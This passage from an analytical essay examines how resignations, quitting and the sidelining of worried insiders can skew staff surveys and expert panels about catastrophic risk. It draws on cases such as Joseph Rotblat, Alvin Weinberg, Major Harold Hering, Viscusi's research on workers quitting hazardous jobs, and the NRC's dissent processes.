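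The two percentages for American protesters who came back would fit a group of 34 people, of whom four returned, one of them to an equal post. With numbers that small, a few different cases could change the comparison of careers. Shapiro also objected that the figures do not show why anyone failed to return. A protester might have stayed away because the presidency changed hands, or because he was sick of government.

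The 8.7% is the share of resigners who protested, not the share of worried officials who resigned. Calculating the latter would require knowing how many worried officials stayed. The other 91.3% of resigners were not necessarily content. Dean Acheson left the Roosevelt administration in 1933 over a serious disagreement about economic policy, and Weisband and Franck counted him as a quiet resigner. An analyst who identified worried leavers by their public statements would miss people like him.

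Some protest resignations may also have little to do with principle. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for leaving President Harry Truman's cabinet on moral grounds. Shapiro quotes Truman's account, in which Ickes had an inflated idea of his own importance and badly wanted to be president. Truman was not a neutral witness, but the example shows why an analyst cannot infer a leaver's beliefs from a resignation letter alone.

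Protest resignations also tend to come in clusters. According to The Intercept's *Should officials resign when the government goes crazy* (2017), George Kenney publicly resigned from the State Department over American policy in Bosnia in the 1990s, and three other young diplomats followed him. Apart from the Watergate resignations of 1973, the previous wave came from officials who opposed the invasion of Cambodia during the Vietnam War. If one departure encourages the next, an organisation could lose several of its most worried people in a few months after losing almost none for years.

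More recent counts are higher but lack a denominator. Common Dreams reported that CREW, a watchdog group, had recorded 72 officials resigning in protest during the first eight months of Donald Trump's second term. The federal government employs more than two million civilians, so these departures could hardly change the workforce's average opinion, though they could change that of a small legal team. Clark (2021), a study of principled resignations in Trump's first term, found that officials often explained their decisions in moral terms and said they found his policies and rhetoric repugnant. We can infer little from these explanations about how likely the officials thought a disaster was.

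### Joseph Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had been working in Liverpool, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He left late that year and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

Rotblat had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and thought that only a rival bomb could deter Hitler from using it. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. This shocked him, he recalled in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985. He also had long talks with the physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race.

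Rotblat kept working for months after Groves's remark. In an interview in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had been very unhappy about it but could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944, American intelligence officers found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, based partly on e-mails with Rotblat, this news made him decide to leave.

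Rotblat had known all along that the bomb would be terrible, and had accepted the danger for the sake of stopping something worse. He left because that justification disappeared and the same level of danger became unacceptable to him, not because he had raised his estimate of it. If someone had asked him in March and again in December how likely a nuclear catastrophe was, his answers might not have shown what had changed.

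Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat later asked why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to deal with the political questions afterwards. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought all of these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

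Some of those who stayed used voice. In July 1945, about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms. As far as anyone knows, only one scientist left the project for reasons of conscience, while dozens who were troubled enough to sign the petition stayed. His departure can hardly have changed the average opinion of the staff.

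Rotblat's colleagues did not get to hear his argument for leaving. When he asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat refuted it, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. According to The New York Review of Books, the officials threatened him with arrest if he told his colleagues the truth. To the other scientists, he appeared to be leaving for family reasons. If anyone else left the same way and never wrote an essay about it, there would be no record of the real reason, which is a good reason to treat the phrase "the only scientist" with some caution.

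Rotblat spoke out after he left the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics, toured Britain with an exhibition about nuclear energy and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

### What happens to the people who stay

When a critic leaves, the group's average opinion changes at once. The people who remain may then change their minds because they no longer hear from the critic. Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes both effects. He wrote that after the moderates leave a group of believers, the remaining discussions are between extreme fanatics and slightly less extreme ones, the group's idea of the middle shifts, and undecided members hear arguments from only one side. He suggested that this might have happened to the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand after a scandal split the movement, but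 he had only hearsay about how fanatical those who stayed became.

At a reactor or laboratory, the equivalent would be losing the engineers who had seen the worst test results. Recruits would never hear their stories, and colleagues who had been unsure would hear fewer reasons to worry.

Yudkowsky also used a case from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman, had predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers sent observers to join the group secretly, and reported that after the prophecy failed, the followers gathered at her house believed more strongly and began looking for converts. Yudkowsky noted that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to arrive, and wondered whether the sceptics had gone first.

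The book's account gives him little support. In a passage quoted in an article on the history site Bunk, the researchers say that at least two people who had shown mild scepticism stayed and "now seemed completely and utterly convinced". Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to escape the discomfort of contradiction, explains their change of belief better than the departure of doubters does.

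The case itself is also now in dispute. Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses archival material to argue that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. In the article on Bunk, Kelly also says he found evidence of manipulation by the researchers and their observers, which would make it hard to know what the group would have done if left alone. A blog post, *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), quotes a report in The Debrief that some people doubt whether his findings completely overturn the established account. Even so, a disputed observation of one small group is poor evidence for either process.

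Research on group polarization gives better evidence about changes of mind. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put about 60 Colorado residents into small groups, mostly liberal in Boulder and mostly conservative in Colorado Springs. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and members gave their private opinions before and after. The liberals generally became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and members of the same group came to agree more closely.

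Nobody left those groups during the discussion, so if people's private answers are reliable, the shift came from members changing their minds. Sunstein explains such shifts partly by the arguments members hear. In a group that leans one way, most arguments favour that side, so members hear new reasons for what they already half believe. They also grow more confident when others agree, and some adjust their opinions to stay in the group's favour.

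He infers from this that departures strengthen the shift, since the people who remain hear fewer opposing arguments. This is reasonable, but the Colorado experiment did not test it because nobody left the groups. To test it, researchers would have to remove dissenters from randomly chosen groups and compare what the remaining members came to believe with what members of the intact groups believed.

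Polarization could make a workforce either more or less worried. If the calm staff of an alarmed safety team got bored and moved to other departments, the same process would leave the team more alarmed. Researchers have often measured how opinions change in groups with fixed membership, but they don't seem to have measured how a hazardous workforce's risk estimates change after its critics leave.

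### When departures make the remaining people speak

In 1970 Hirschman treated exit mainly as something that weakens voice. For decades East Germany seemed to prove him right. More than two million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Afterwards the government expelled some critics or let West Germany pay for their release. Poland, whose dissidents had no second Polish state to move to, developed a much stronger opposition.

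In 1989 exit and voice worked together in East Germany, and Hirschman revised his view in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, and thousands of East Germans escaped through it or crowded into West German embassies. Protests grew at home in the same weeks. Some early demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out, while others began to answer, "We're staying here." The Berlin Wall fell in November.

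Hirschman argued that exit had changed from a private decision into a public event. In 1985, mainly the neighbours noticed when a family slipped away, but everyone could watch the crowds at the embassies on West German television. The departures showed that discontent was widespread and that the government was losing control. They also shook loyal citizens who had never protested but now saw friends and colleagues leaving. His essay is a historical interpretation and can't establish how many people would have protested if the border had stayed closed.

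Pfaff and Kim (2003), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action*, compared records of emigration and protest across East German counties. They expected emigration to have two opposing effects. People who stay learn from it that others are unhappy too, which encourages protest, but they also lose the friends and organisers on whom protest depends. Consistent with this, protest increased with emigration up to a point and then declined.

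Discontent might have caused both the emigration and the protest, so finding more of both in the same county doesn't prove that one caused the other. The decline in protest at high levels of emigration is harder to explain that way, because more discontent should have meant more protest throughout.

Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, found a way round this problem for Sweden, which lost a large part of its population to the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Severe frosts in the 1860s ruined harvests and started a first wave of emigration. More people left frost-hit places that were close to a port, because the journey was cheaper, and they made it easier for relatives and neighbours to follow for decades. The researchers used the combination of frost and distance to a port to isolate differences in emigration that local politics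 had not caused. They also controlled for the separate effects of frost and distance, since each might have affected politics in other ways.

Places with more emigration later had higher labour movement membership, more strike participation and more votes for parties that wanted political change. Their local governments also spent more on welfare and were more likely to adopt inclusive institutions. One likely reason is that workers who could credibly threaten to leave for America had more bargaining power at home, as Hirschman's account of loyalty would predict.

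Swedish farm workers emigrated mostly to escape poverty, and a state can't replace lost citizens as easily as a company replaces its staff. The study also measured what people did, so it gives no direct evidence of what they believed. Still, it is a reason not to assume that dissent within an organisation falls when unhappy members leave. After Jacob Coxon resigned, senior staff at Anthropic endorsed warnings like his, which might be a recent counterexample, though they might have spoken anyway.

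Departures could even make a workforce sound more worried while its members became less worried on average. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 staff are seriously alarmed, but only two of them say so publicly. Eight of the silent ones resign together, and the shock prompts seven of the ten remaining silent worriers to speak out. Of the 92 staff who are left, 13% are seriously alarmed, down from 20%, but almost 10% say so publicly, up from 2%. A journalist counting public statements would report growing alarm, even though an anonymous survey would show a decline.

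## Do people who learn of a danger quit their jobs?

Some do, but danger seems to explain only a small part of why people leave. Hirschman left open whether people become more likely to leave a job when they come to see it as more dangerous. Economists have tested this, mainly among workers whose jobs could injure or kill them.

### How workers learn about a hazard

People often accept a job with only a vague idea of its dangers. They learn more from their own accidents and their colleagues', and some then decide that the pay is not worth the risk and quit. The economist W. Kip Viscusi developed this idea into a model of learning and quitting. He called such behaviour adaptive in *Job hazards and worker quit rates* (1979).

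Viscusi and Moore (1991), in *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials*, give a version with two periods. A worker chooses between a safe job and a risky one. Let p be the probability she gives to getting through a period of the risky job without an injury. A safe first period raises that probability to p⁺, and an injury lowers it to p⁻. After an injury, she stays only if

p⁻ × U(wage) + (1 − p⁻) × V(benefit) ≥ 0

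Here U is what the wage is worth to her when healthy, and V is what the injury payment is worth to her when hurt. Both are relative to the safe job, which counts as zero. After a safe period she always stays, because the job now looks better than when she accepted it. People are also more willing to try a job whose risks are unclear if they can quit after a bad first period.

Suppose a new worker is as confident in her guess about a job's danger as if she had watched 20 people do it for a year and seen one injury. She puts the annual risk at 1 in 20, or 5%. An injury in her first year raises her estimate to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, and a safe year lowers it to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If she thinks the wage is worth the risk only below 8%, she quits after an injury. A colleague who started with the same guess and has had ten safe years puts the risk at 1 in 30, or 3.3%. An injury raises his estimate to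 2 in 31, or 6.5%, so if he has the same 8% limit, he stays.

Now suppose 1,000 such workers start together, and 50 of them quit after an injury in the first year. The stayers estimate the risk at 4.8%, slightly below the average estimate of 5.0% among all 1,000. If 200 had been injured and quit, the average among all 1,000 would have been 5.7%, but the stayers' estimate would still have been 4.8%. In this simple case, where people learn only from their own injuries, a survey of stayers would produce the same estimate whether the job injures one newcomer in 20 or one in five.

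### Viscusi's claim about a third of quits

*Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Conner, 1984) summarises Viscusi's 1979 findings. Workers in riskier industries were more likely to see risks in their own jobs, and those who saw risks earned extra pay for them. Even so, people in high-risk jobs behaved as if they were still learning about the risks, and quit when their experiences were bad enough, given the wage.

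According to Viscusi and Moore, the link between risk and quitting in that earlier work was similar whether risk was measured with industry data or with workers' own assessments. This is useful because selective exit depends on what people believe, which accident records don't show. But the available measures of belief were crude. *The Value of Risks to Life and Health* (Viscusi 1993) describes two University of Michigan surveys that recorded whether workers believed they faced hazards in their jobs. A yes or no doesn't show how large a worker thought the risk was, and a mildly concerned worker and a terrified one could both answer yes.

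Viscusi later made a much stronger claim. In a 1991 article, *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market*, he wrote that one-third of manufacturing quits came from workers learning about risks and finding the pay insufficient. In *Job Safety*, he raised this to "more than one-third" of all workers who quit manufacturing jobs and attributed the figure to "survey results".

He does not name the survey or explain the calculation in either article. A researcher could get such a figure by asking people why they left, or by using a statistical model to estimate how much quitting would fall if the hazards disappeared. The second estimate can include people who quit for other reasons, because hazardous jobs may also be dirty, exhausting or badly run. It is hard to give the figure much weight without knowing which method he used.

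Viscusi argued that the cost of replacing these workers gives employers a reason to make jobs safer, and that such market pressures do a lot for safety without government regulation. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, disputes a related part of his research on whether wages compensate workers for the risks they take.

*Job Safety* also describes a study of 496 workers. In the industries with the fewest injuries, 24% considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in the industries with the most, which included logging and meat products. The loggers knew their jobs were dangerous and were still doing them, so a workforce can be fully aware of a hazard without having lost the people who noticed it.

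### Warning labels at four chemical plants

It is hard to tell from a survey whether people quit because they learned of a hazard or because of something else about a hazardous job. Viscusi and O'Conner instead ran an experiment at four chemical plants, testing how workers responded to different warning labels on chemicals. Viscusi reported that the workers' initial assessment of their accident risk matched the published accident rate.

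The warnings could change both how risky the workers thought the job was and how willing they were to do it. Viscusi wrote in his 1991 article that the amount of new information a label gave mattered, rather than the level of risk it conveyed. If that is true more widely, a danger that comes as a surprise might cause more departures than a more serious one that everyone already knows about. Worried workers would then leave in bursts after bad news, and a staff survey could become less representative within a few months.

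But people who say they would refuse a job may not quit the one they have. In Viscusi and Moore's data, 14% of workers with at least three years in their jobs were looking at least somewhat hard for another one, including 8% who were looking very hard. Only 3% had changed jobs in the past year. Among newer workers, 22% were looking at least somewhat hard and 10% had changed jobs. The labelling experiment is therefore stronger evidence that information alarms people than that it makes them quit.

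### New staff and long-serving staff

Viscusi and Moore used survey data on 857 American workers from 1981 to 1983 and matched each worker to the rate of fatal accidents in their state and industry. They expected danger to affect quitting more among people who had been in a job long enough to understand it. Workers with at least three years' tenure were significantly more likely to quit where the death rate was higher, but the rate made no significant difference among newer workers.

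A second risk term in the study's model complicates this result. It multiplies the death rate by the share of a worker's pay that injury compensation would replace. Better compensation reduced quitting among longer-serving workers. If the two terms use the same scale, as their definitions suggest, then at the average replacement rate of 70% their effects roughly cancel out for job-hunting, while the compensation effect is larger for actual quits. The study therefore supports the idea that people leave dangerous jobs when they aren't insured against the danger, but it doesn't clearly show that dangerous industries lose more of their experienced staff.

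*Uncertainty over Fatality Risks and the Value of Statistical Life* (Chikitani, 2021) used Brazilian records that link workers to their employers to identify people who had the same occupation and workplace as someone who died in a work accident. It compared them with workers who had lost a colleague to a cause unrelated to work. Both groups had to cope with grief and disruption, but only the first had new evidence that their own job could kill them.

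In the year of the death, the first group was 1.29 percentage points more likely to quit than the second, an increase of 16%. The two groups had behaved similarly in earlier years. Chikitani found no sign that the work accidents had made the jobs more dangerous. People who quit after a fatal accident also seemed to struggle to find another formal job, which suggests they left to get away from the old job rather than to take a better one.

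The extra quitting occurred among newer staff. Workers with at least three years' tenure did not react, which is the reverse of what Viscusi and Moore found. The learning model can explain both results. It takes time to discover how dangerous an industry is on average, so a high accident rate affects people who have been there for years. A single death is a bigger surprise to a new worker than to a colleague with ten safe years. But because the model can explain opposite results, each is weaker evidence for it. Chikitani is also less sure that learning explains the pattern than that the extra quits occurred, because long-serving workers might simply mind danger less.

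Some of the extra quits may also have been protests by angry people whose estimates of their own risk had barely changed. A fatal accident can turn people against the employer who failed to prevent it, whereas a colleague's heart attack usually does not.

Viscusi's *Sex Differences in Worker Quitting* (1980) gives some further support to the learning model. In a sample of almost 6,000 workers, women were more likely to quit in hazardous industries. Viscusi thought this was probably because they had been less certain beforehand whether such jobs would suit them.

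Chikitani's work also addresses survivorship bias. People who have chosen a job tend to be optimistic about its dangers, which is partly why they are in it. Economists who ignore this will assume that workers knowingly accepted the full risk, and so will underestimate how much people would pay for safety. In Chikitani's estimates for Brazil, correcting this error raised the value of preventing one death from $0.73 million to $1.10 million.

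### Cancer risks and other reasons for leaving

An accident is easy to notice, but a worker may not know for decades that a chemical has caused cancer. Robinson (1990), in *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer*, asked whether people respond to this delayed danger too. Government engineers had toured 5,000 American workplaces and recorded which chemicals people were exposed to. Robinson ranked 231 occupations using an index that combined these records with toxicity data on 114 carcinogens. Laboratory technicians, biologists, chemists and hairdressers were near the top.

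Robinson then matched the index to surveys of 1,837 workers, who were 31 years old on average. People in occupations with a high cancer index were much more likely to report unhealthy conditions, so they had noticed at least some of the danger. He also looked at who quit over the following two years and who said they would vote for a union, a form of voice.

| | Chance of quitting | Chance of supporting a union |
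|---|---|---|
| Rise of four standard deviations in the cancer index | +5.6 points | +8.5 points |
| Worker reports high exposure to unhealthy conditions | +3.4 points | +11.8 points |

Telling an interviewer that you would vote for a union is much easier than quitting, so the comparison does not show that people prefer voice in general. But it fits Hirschman's view that many unhappy people will try to change a place before they leave it. The estimates for quitting are also imprecise. They are statistically significant in a test that looks only for an increase, but would narrowly miss significance in the stricter test that allows for a change in either direction.

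Robinson's figures suggest that health risks could account for a small share of quitting. About 22.4% of the workers reported unhealthy conditions. If these conditions raised their chance of quitting by 3.4 percentage points, they added about 0.8 points to the overall quit rate of 17.8%, or roughly 4% of it. A similar calculation with the cancer index gives about 5%. Both figures are far below the third that Viscusi claimed, though his claim covered all job hazards in manufacturing, while Robinson studied health risks among younger workers in many industries.

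Most of the quitting must have had other causes, and Robinson identified some of them. People quit less if they earned more, had been in the job longer or belonged to a union. In his statistical model, poor promotion prospects had about 1.6 times the effect of unhealthy conditions, and more than twice as many people complained of them. Health hazards still mattered to the people who faced them, since reporting unhealthy conditions had about the same effect on quitting as earning 36% less.

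We can use the same numbers to estimate survivorship bias. If 22.4% of a cohort report unhealthy conditions and people quit at the rates Robinson's results imply, 21.7% of those still there after two years report them. If the rates never changed and nobody changed their mind, the share would still be 19% after ten years. A survey of the stayers would therefore slightly understate the cohort's concern.

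If a third of all quits happened because people who reported unhealthy conditions had discovered a hazard, the share would fall to about 17% in two years, so the source of Viscusi's figure matters a lot. Robinson's estimate could also be too low. The workers he studied had been in their jobs for nearly five years on average when they were surveyed about conditions, so anyone who had discovered a hazard and left within months was already missing from the data.

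### From personal danger to public danger

These workers could end their exposure by quitting, but an insider who fears a catastrophe that would affect everyone could not, so the size of the effect may differ for such insiders.

Such an insider also has much less experience to learn from. Factory workers see accidents, but a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose an engineer thinks her plant's annual chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After ten uneventful years, she should still give the higher figure a probability of 47.5%. If she treated those years as being as reassuring as they would be in an ordinary job, she would become far calmer than the evidence justified. In that case, long-serving staff could sound confident even if none of their worried colleagues had left.

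She would change her estimate more after a failed test, a near miss or a persuasive argument. The labelling experiment and the Brazilian deaths suggest that new information of this kind can make some people leave, but neither shows what happens when the danger is mainly to others. Officials who oppose their own government's policies are closer to that situation. But the counts of American protest resignations don't give the share of opponents who left, so they can't be compared with Robinson's 3.4 points.

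In Viscusi's model, a high enough wage compensates a worker for their own risk. A salary can also persuade a worried insider to stay, even though it does not compensate the other people a catastrophe would harm.

The model also assumes that people have somewhere safer to go. Robinson (1986), in *Hazard Pay in Unsafe Jobs*, pointed out that many workers have built up seniority benefits they are reluctant to give up, even when they have convincing evidence of a hazard. Some join unions or go on strike instead. Others protest individually until their employer fires them. A study that counts only voluntary quits would miss those departures, even though worry about a hazard led to them.

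## Dismissal, demotion and exclusion of people who raise concerns

Managers can stop a worried employee's opinion from counting without firing her. They can move her to another job, end her project, withdraw her access to information or stop inviting her to meetings. These are forms of sidelining, which means taking influence, resources or access from a person who raises concerns, whether or not she also loses her job. Hirschman distinguished between exit, which means leaving an organization, and voice, which means raising concerns within it. A sidelined employee has chosen voice, but her managers have reduced the number of people who hear her.

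### Who would still appear in a survey

Most sidelined people would still receive a staff survey, but the organisers of an expert panel would be less likely to pick them.

| What managers do | Would a staff survey include her? | Would an expert panel? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss her | No | Perhaps, if the organisers look beyond current staff |
| Demote or reassign her | Yes, but a survey of her old team would miss her | Less likely, since she no longer holds the relevant post |
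| Cut her project's funds | Yes, until her contract runs out | Less likely as she stops publishing on the subject |
| Withdraw her clearance or access | Yes, unless her job depends on it | Perhaps, but she would lack recent information |
| Leave her out of meetings and working groups | Yes | Not on the groups that leave her out |

*Stifling Dissent*, a Project On Government Oversight report on how six US agencies handle internal disagreement, gives examples. Raymond Gallucci, a scientist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, filed three formal dissents. He wrote in 2017 that managers had since left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. He retired the next year, and until then any staff survey could have included him. At the State Department, Peter Van Buren lost his security clearance and access to its headquarters after publishing a critical memoir about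 rebuilding Iraq. He considered this retaliation and resigned in 2012.

Excluding one person changes the average estimate of a small panel far more than that of a large survey. Suppose nine members of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the tenth puts it at 40%. The panel's mean is 8.5% with her and 5% without her. If she were dismissed from a staff of 1,000, the mean in a staff survey would barely change.

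### Alvin Weinberg at Oak Ridge

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee until 1973. The laboratory depended on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Weinberg was enthusiastic about nuclear power. He had proposed water-cooled reactors for submarines and spent part of the early 1960s travelling abroad to promote nuclear energy.

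Weinberg fell out with the AEC partly over which reactor to build. The main goal of the agency's programme was a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal. A breeder produces more fuel than it uses, and Weinberg wanted one too, but he preferred his own laboratory's design, which ran on fuel dissolved in molten salt. His laboratory was also asking awkward questions about reactor safety. Congress trusted Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor division, and Weinberg thought Shaw had very little confidence in him.

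Congressman Chet Holifield, a powerful supporter of the AEC's programme, eventually lost patience with Weinberg. Weinberg recalled in his 1994 autobiography that Holifield told him that if he was concerned about the safety of reactors, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy" (reproduced in Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography*). Weinberg was speechless. Touran, a nuclear engineer, writes in his published notes on the book that a colleague, Floyd Culler, defended Weinberg. Weinberg lost his job soon afterwards, which came as a shock.

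Weinberg gave two reasons for losing his job, although the remark makes it sound as though safety was the only one. He wrote that Shaw distrusted the laboratory because it was promoting the wrong breeder and, even more, because it was being troublesome about safety. An official who has committed his agency to one design has an ordinary reason to replace a laboratory director who keeps campaigning for another. We can't tell whether Weinberg would have kept his job if he had given up either argument. This is also his own account, and the site that chose the extracts promotes the kind of reactor he favoured.

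It is just as hard to say how Weinberg's departure changed the average risk estimate among nuclear insiders. He believed that nuclear energy was, on balance, safe, clean and necessary. In 1972 he called it a Faustian bargain, because society would get inexhaustible energy but would need unusually vigilant and long-lasting institutions to look after it. The phrase made him unpopular in the industry. According to Touran, Weinberg also told a workshop before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that a meltdown was highly likely in the coming decades and would bankrupt a utility without hurting anyone. He would have counted as worried in a survey about meltdowns, but perhaps not in one about mass deaths.

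Weinberg had himself refused to release a report by a colleague at Oak Ridge on the worst possible consequences of a reactor accident. He objected that it didn't explain how such an accident could happen.

A survey of Oak Ridge staff would have missed Weinberg after he left, but the organiser of an expert panel could easily have found him. He worked on energy policy in Washington and then at a research institute that looked for reactors that could not melt down. He came to think that leaving Oak Ridge was the best thing that could have happened to him, but he lost control of a large laboratory's staff and money. The molten-salt project shrank and then ended. When a project ends, its engineers have to find other work even if nobody has dismissed them for their opinions. A later survey of reactor designers would then include fewer people who could compare the official design with a rival.

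### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had served with a rescue unit in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer in 1973 when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. When he appealed, the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did, because he was a human being, but he lost the appeal and his military career ended.

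The Air Force had a serious reason for wanting officers who would not hesitate. Nuclear deterrence works only if an enemy expects crews to launch when ordered, and it would be weaker if each crew first had to decide whether the president was of sound mind. But Hering had not refused an order. He had asked what safeguard applied to the president, in a system that had many against rogue officers.

The American armed forces screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons and continue to monitor them. Commanders can remove people for drug use or emotional instability, and they also look for a positive attitude towards nuclear duty. This makes an unauthorised launch less likely, so crews who say they aren't worried about one may well be right. The same screening can remove officers who doubt whether an authorised order would be sound. Suppose 10 of 100 trainees have such doubts and the Air Force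 removes eight of those 10. The share of doubters falls from 10% to about 2%, although nobody has changed their mind and an unsound order is no less likely.

Officers who see what happens to a colleague like Hering also learn not to ask. If a survey of launch crews found few doubters, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the others had left or had stopped voicing their doubts. The survey also wouldn't directly measure how likely officers think an insane order is, since an officer can think one very unlikely and still want to know what to do if it arrives.

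### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC, which took over reactor regulation from the AEC in 1975, set up a formal channel for dissent in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. An employee or contractor who disagrees with a final decision can file a Differing Professional Opinion. A panel, normally of at least three people, reviews it. One member comes from a list the dissenter provides. A senior official then decides, and an employee who still disagrees can appeal.

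In 2006 the agency added the Non-Concurrence Process for decisions it has not yet finalised. Employees who helped create or review a document can use the process (NRC, 2014). From 2010 to 2018, staff used it about 15 times a year and filed just over three Differing Professional Opinions a year, according to POGO.

In January 2018 the NRC circulated an internal study of reprisal by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both processes. It released the study that June, with some figures blacked out, in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 2015 survey of all staff, 77% said it was safe to speak up most of the time, compared with 45% in 1998. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, adds that 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. About 15% would not use the formal channels, and most of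 them feared the consequences.

In the same survey, 20% of respondents had heard within the past year of someone who got a negative reaction from a supervisor for raising a differing view. That figure can exceed the rate of retaliation, because many people can hear about the same case. In an agency where 2,400 people answer a survey, 20% is 480 people, and ten cases would be enough to produce that number if about 50 colleagues heard about each one.

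The agency also surveyed departing staff, whom most employers' published figures on speaking up leave out. Between January 2014 and March 2017, 7% of the leavers who responded named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision. If a tenth of the staff left in that period, and fear was as common among leavers who didn't respond, then 0.7% of the staff would have left partly out of fear. In 2017, 17% of the staff who answered a government survey did not believe they could raise concerns without negative consequences. The questions differ, and some frightened leavers may have given another reason or none. Even so, many more people at the NRC seem to have stayed despite being afraid than to have left because of it.

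### Nine dissenters, or perhaps one

The NRC's most alarming figures come from surveys of people who had used its formal channels, and very few responded. The agency blacked out the results for those who had filed Differing Professional Opinions, but Lochbaum, then at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained a full copy. He noticed that the 2013 results included 11% and 22%, which match one and two people out of nine. In 2016 every result was 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent.

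POGO reported that 100% of respondents in the 2016 survey suffered negative consequences, which is accurate but would also be true if only one employee had responded. Utility Dive, a trade publication, likewise wrote that all the responses described exclusion from work and missed advancement. Neither survey can be used to estimate the rate of retaliation. If three of nine people report reprisal, the true rate among all dissenters could plausibly be from less than a tenth to more than two thirds.

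In a blog post, the NRC (2014) said it had surveyed "the 12 who remain at the NRC" among those who had filed Differing Professional Opinions. Its attempt to measure reprisal therefore missed anyone who had filed one and then left the agency, even if they left because of reprisal. This survivorship bias could have made reprisal look rarer than it was, although dissenters with grievances may have been more willing to reply, which would have made it look more common.

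Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* gives the 2013 survey results for the Non-Concurrence Process. 75% of respondents reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought they had missed promotions. The article does not give the number of respondents. These percentages would fit six, five and two people out of eight, but they would also fit a larger group. The survey also found that 32% felt the agency had fully considered their views, which would not fit eight people, so the questions may have had different numbers of respondents.

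In 2010 the NRC's inspector general, who investigates complaints independently of the agency's managers, reviewed dissenters' performance ratings. In several cases the rating fell in the period right after the dissent, but the inspector general could not establish that the dissent was the cause. The agency's offices knew of about five reports of reprisal in three years. Pedersen concluded that the data did not establish that reprisal was pervasive, and warned readers not to generalise from the surveys of dissenters or to dismiss them.

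Lochbaum disagreed, arguing that the agency plainly met the study's definition of a chilled work environment, which is one where several people or groups perceive that managers discourage or punish dissent. He is right about the definition, but it covers what people fear, so meeting it doesn't show how many dissenters were punished.

The share of NRC staff who thought they could raise concerns without negative consequences rose from 65% in 2016 to 69% in 2017. In late 2018, an NRC report recommended 20 changes to the dissent processes, mainly to settle disagreements earlier and reduce managers' work. The agency accepted all of them and had completed 12 by the time POGO reported in 2020. It also asked its human resources office to lead neutral fact-finding when employees allege retaliation. POGO pointed out that such an office may have helped carry out the action an employee is complaining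 about.

### How often people who report problems suffer for it

Larger surveys give rates of retaliation from about a fifth to well over half, depending on who answers and what counts as retaliation. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports a 1980 survey of the federal workforce by the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals. Among people who had reported wrongdoing and whose managers knew it, 55% said nothing had happened to them, about 11% said managers had given them credit, and about 20% said they had faced reprisal or a threat of it. The rest described a bad experience short of reprisal, such as unhappy colleagues.

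*Blowing the Whistle* reports that in surveys of federal employees in 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought their managers had identified them as the source of a report perceived reprisal or threats. Respondents also said that saving lives mattered more to them than punishment or reward when deciding whether to report something. If they meant it, people who fear a catastrophe may speak up in circumstances where someone who had noticed a padded expense claim would not.

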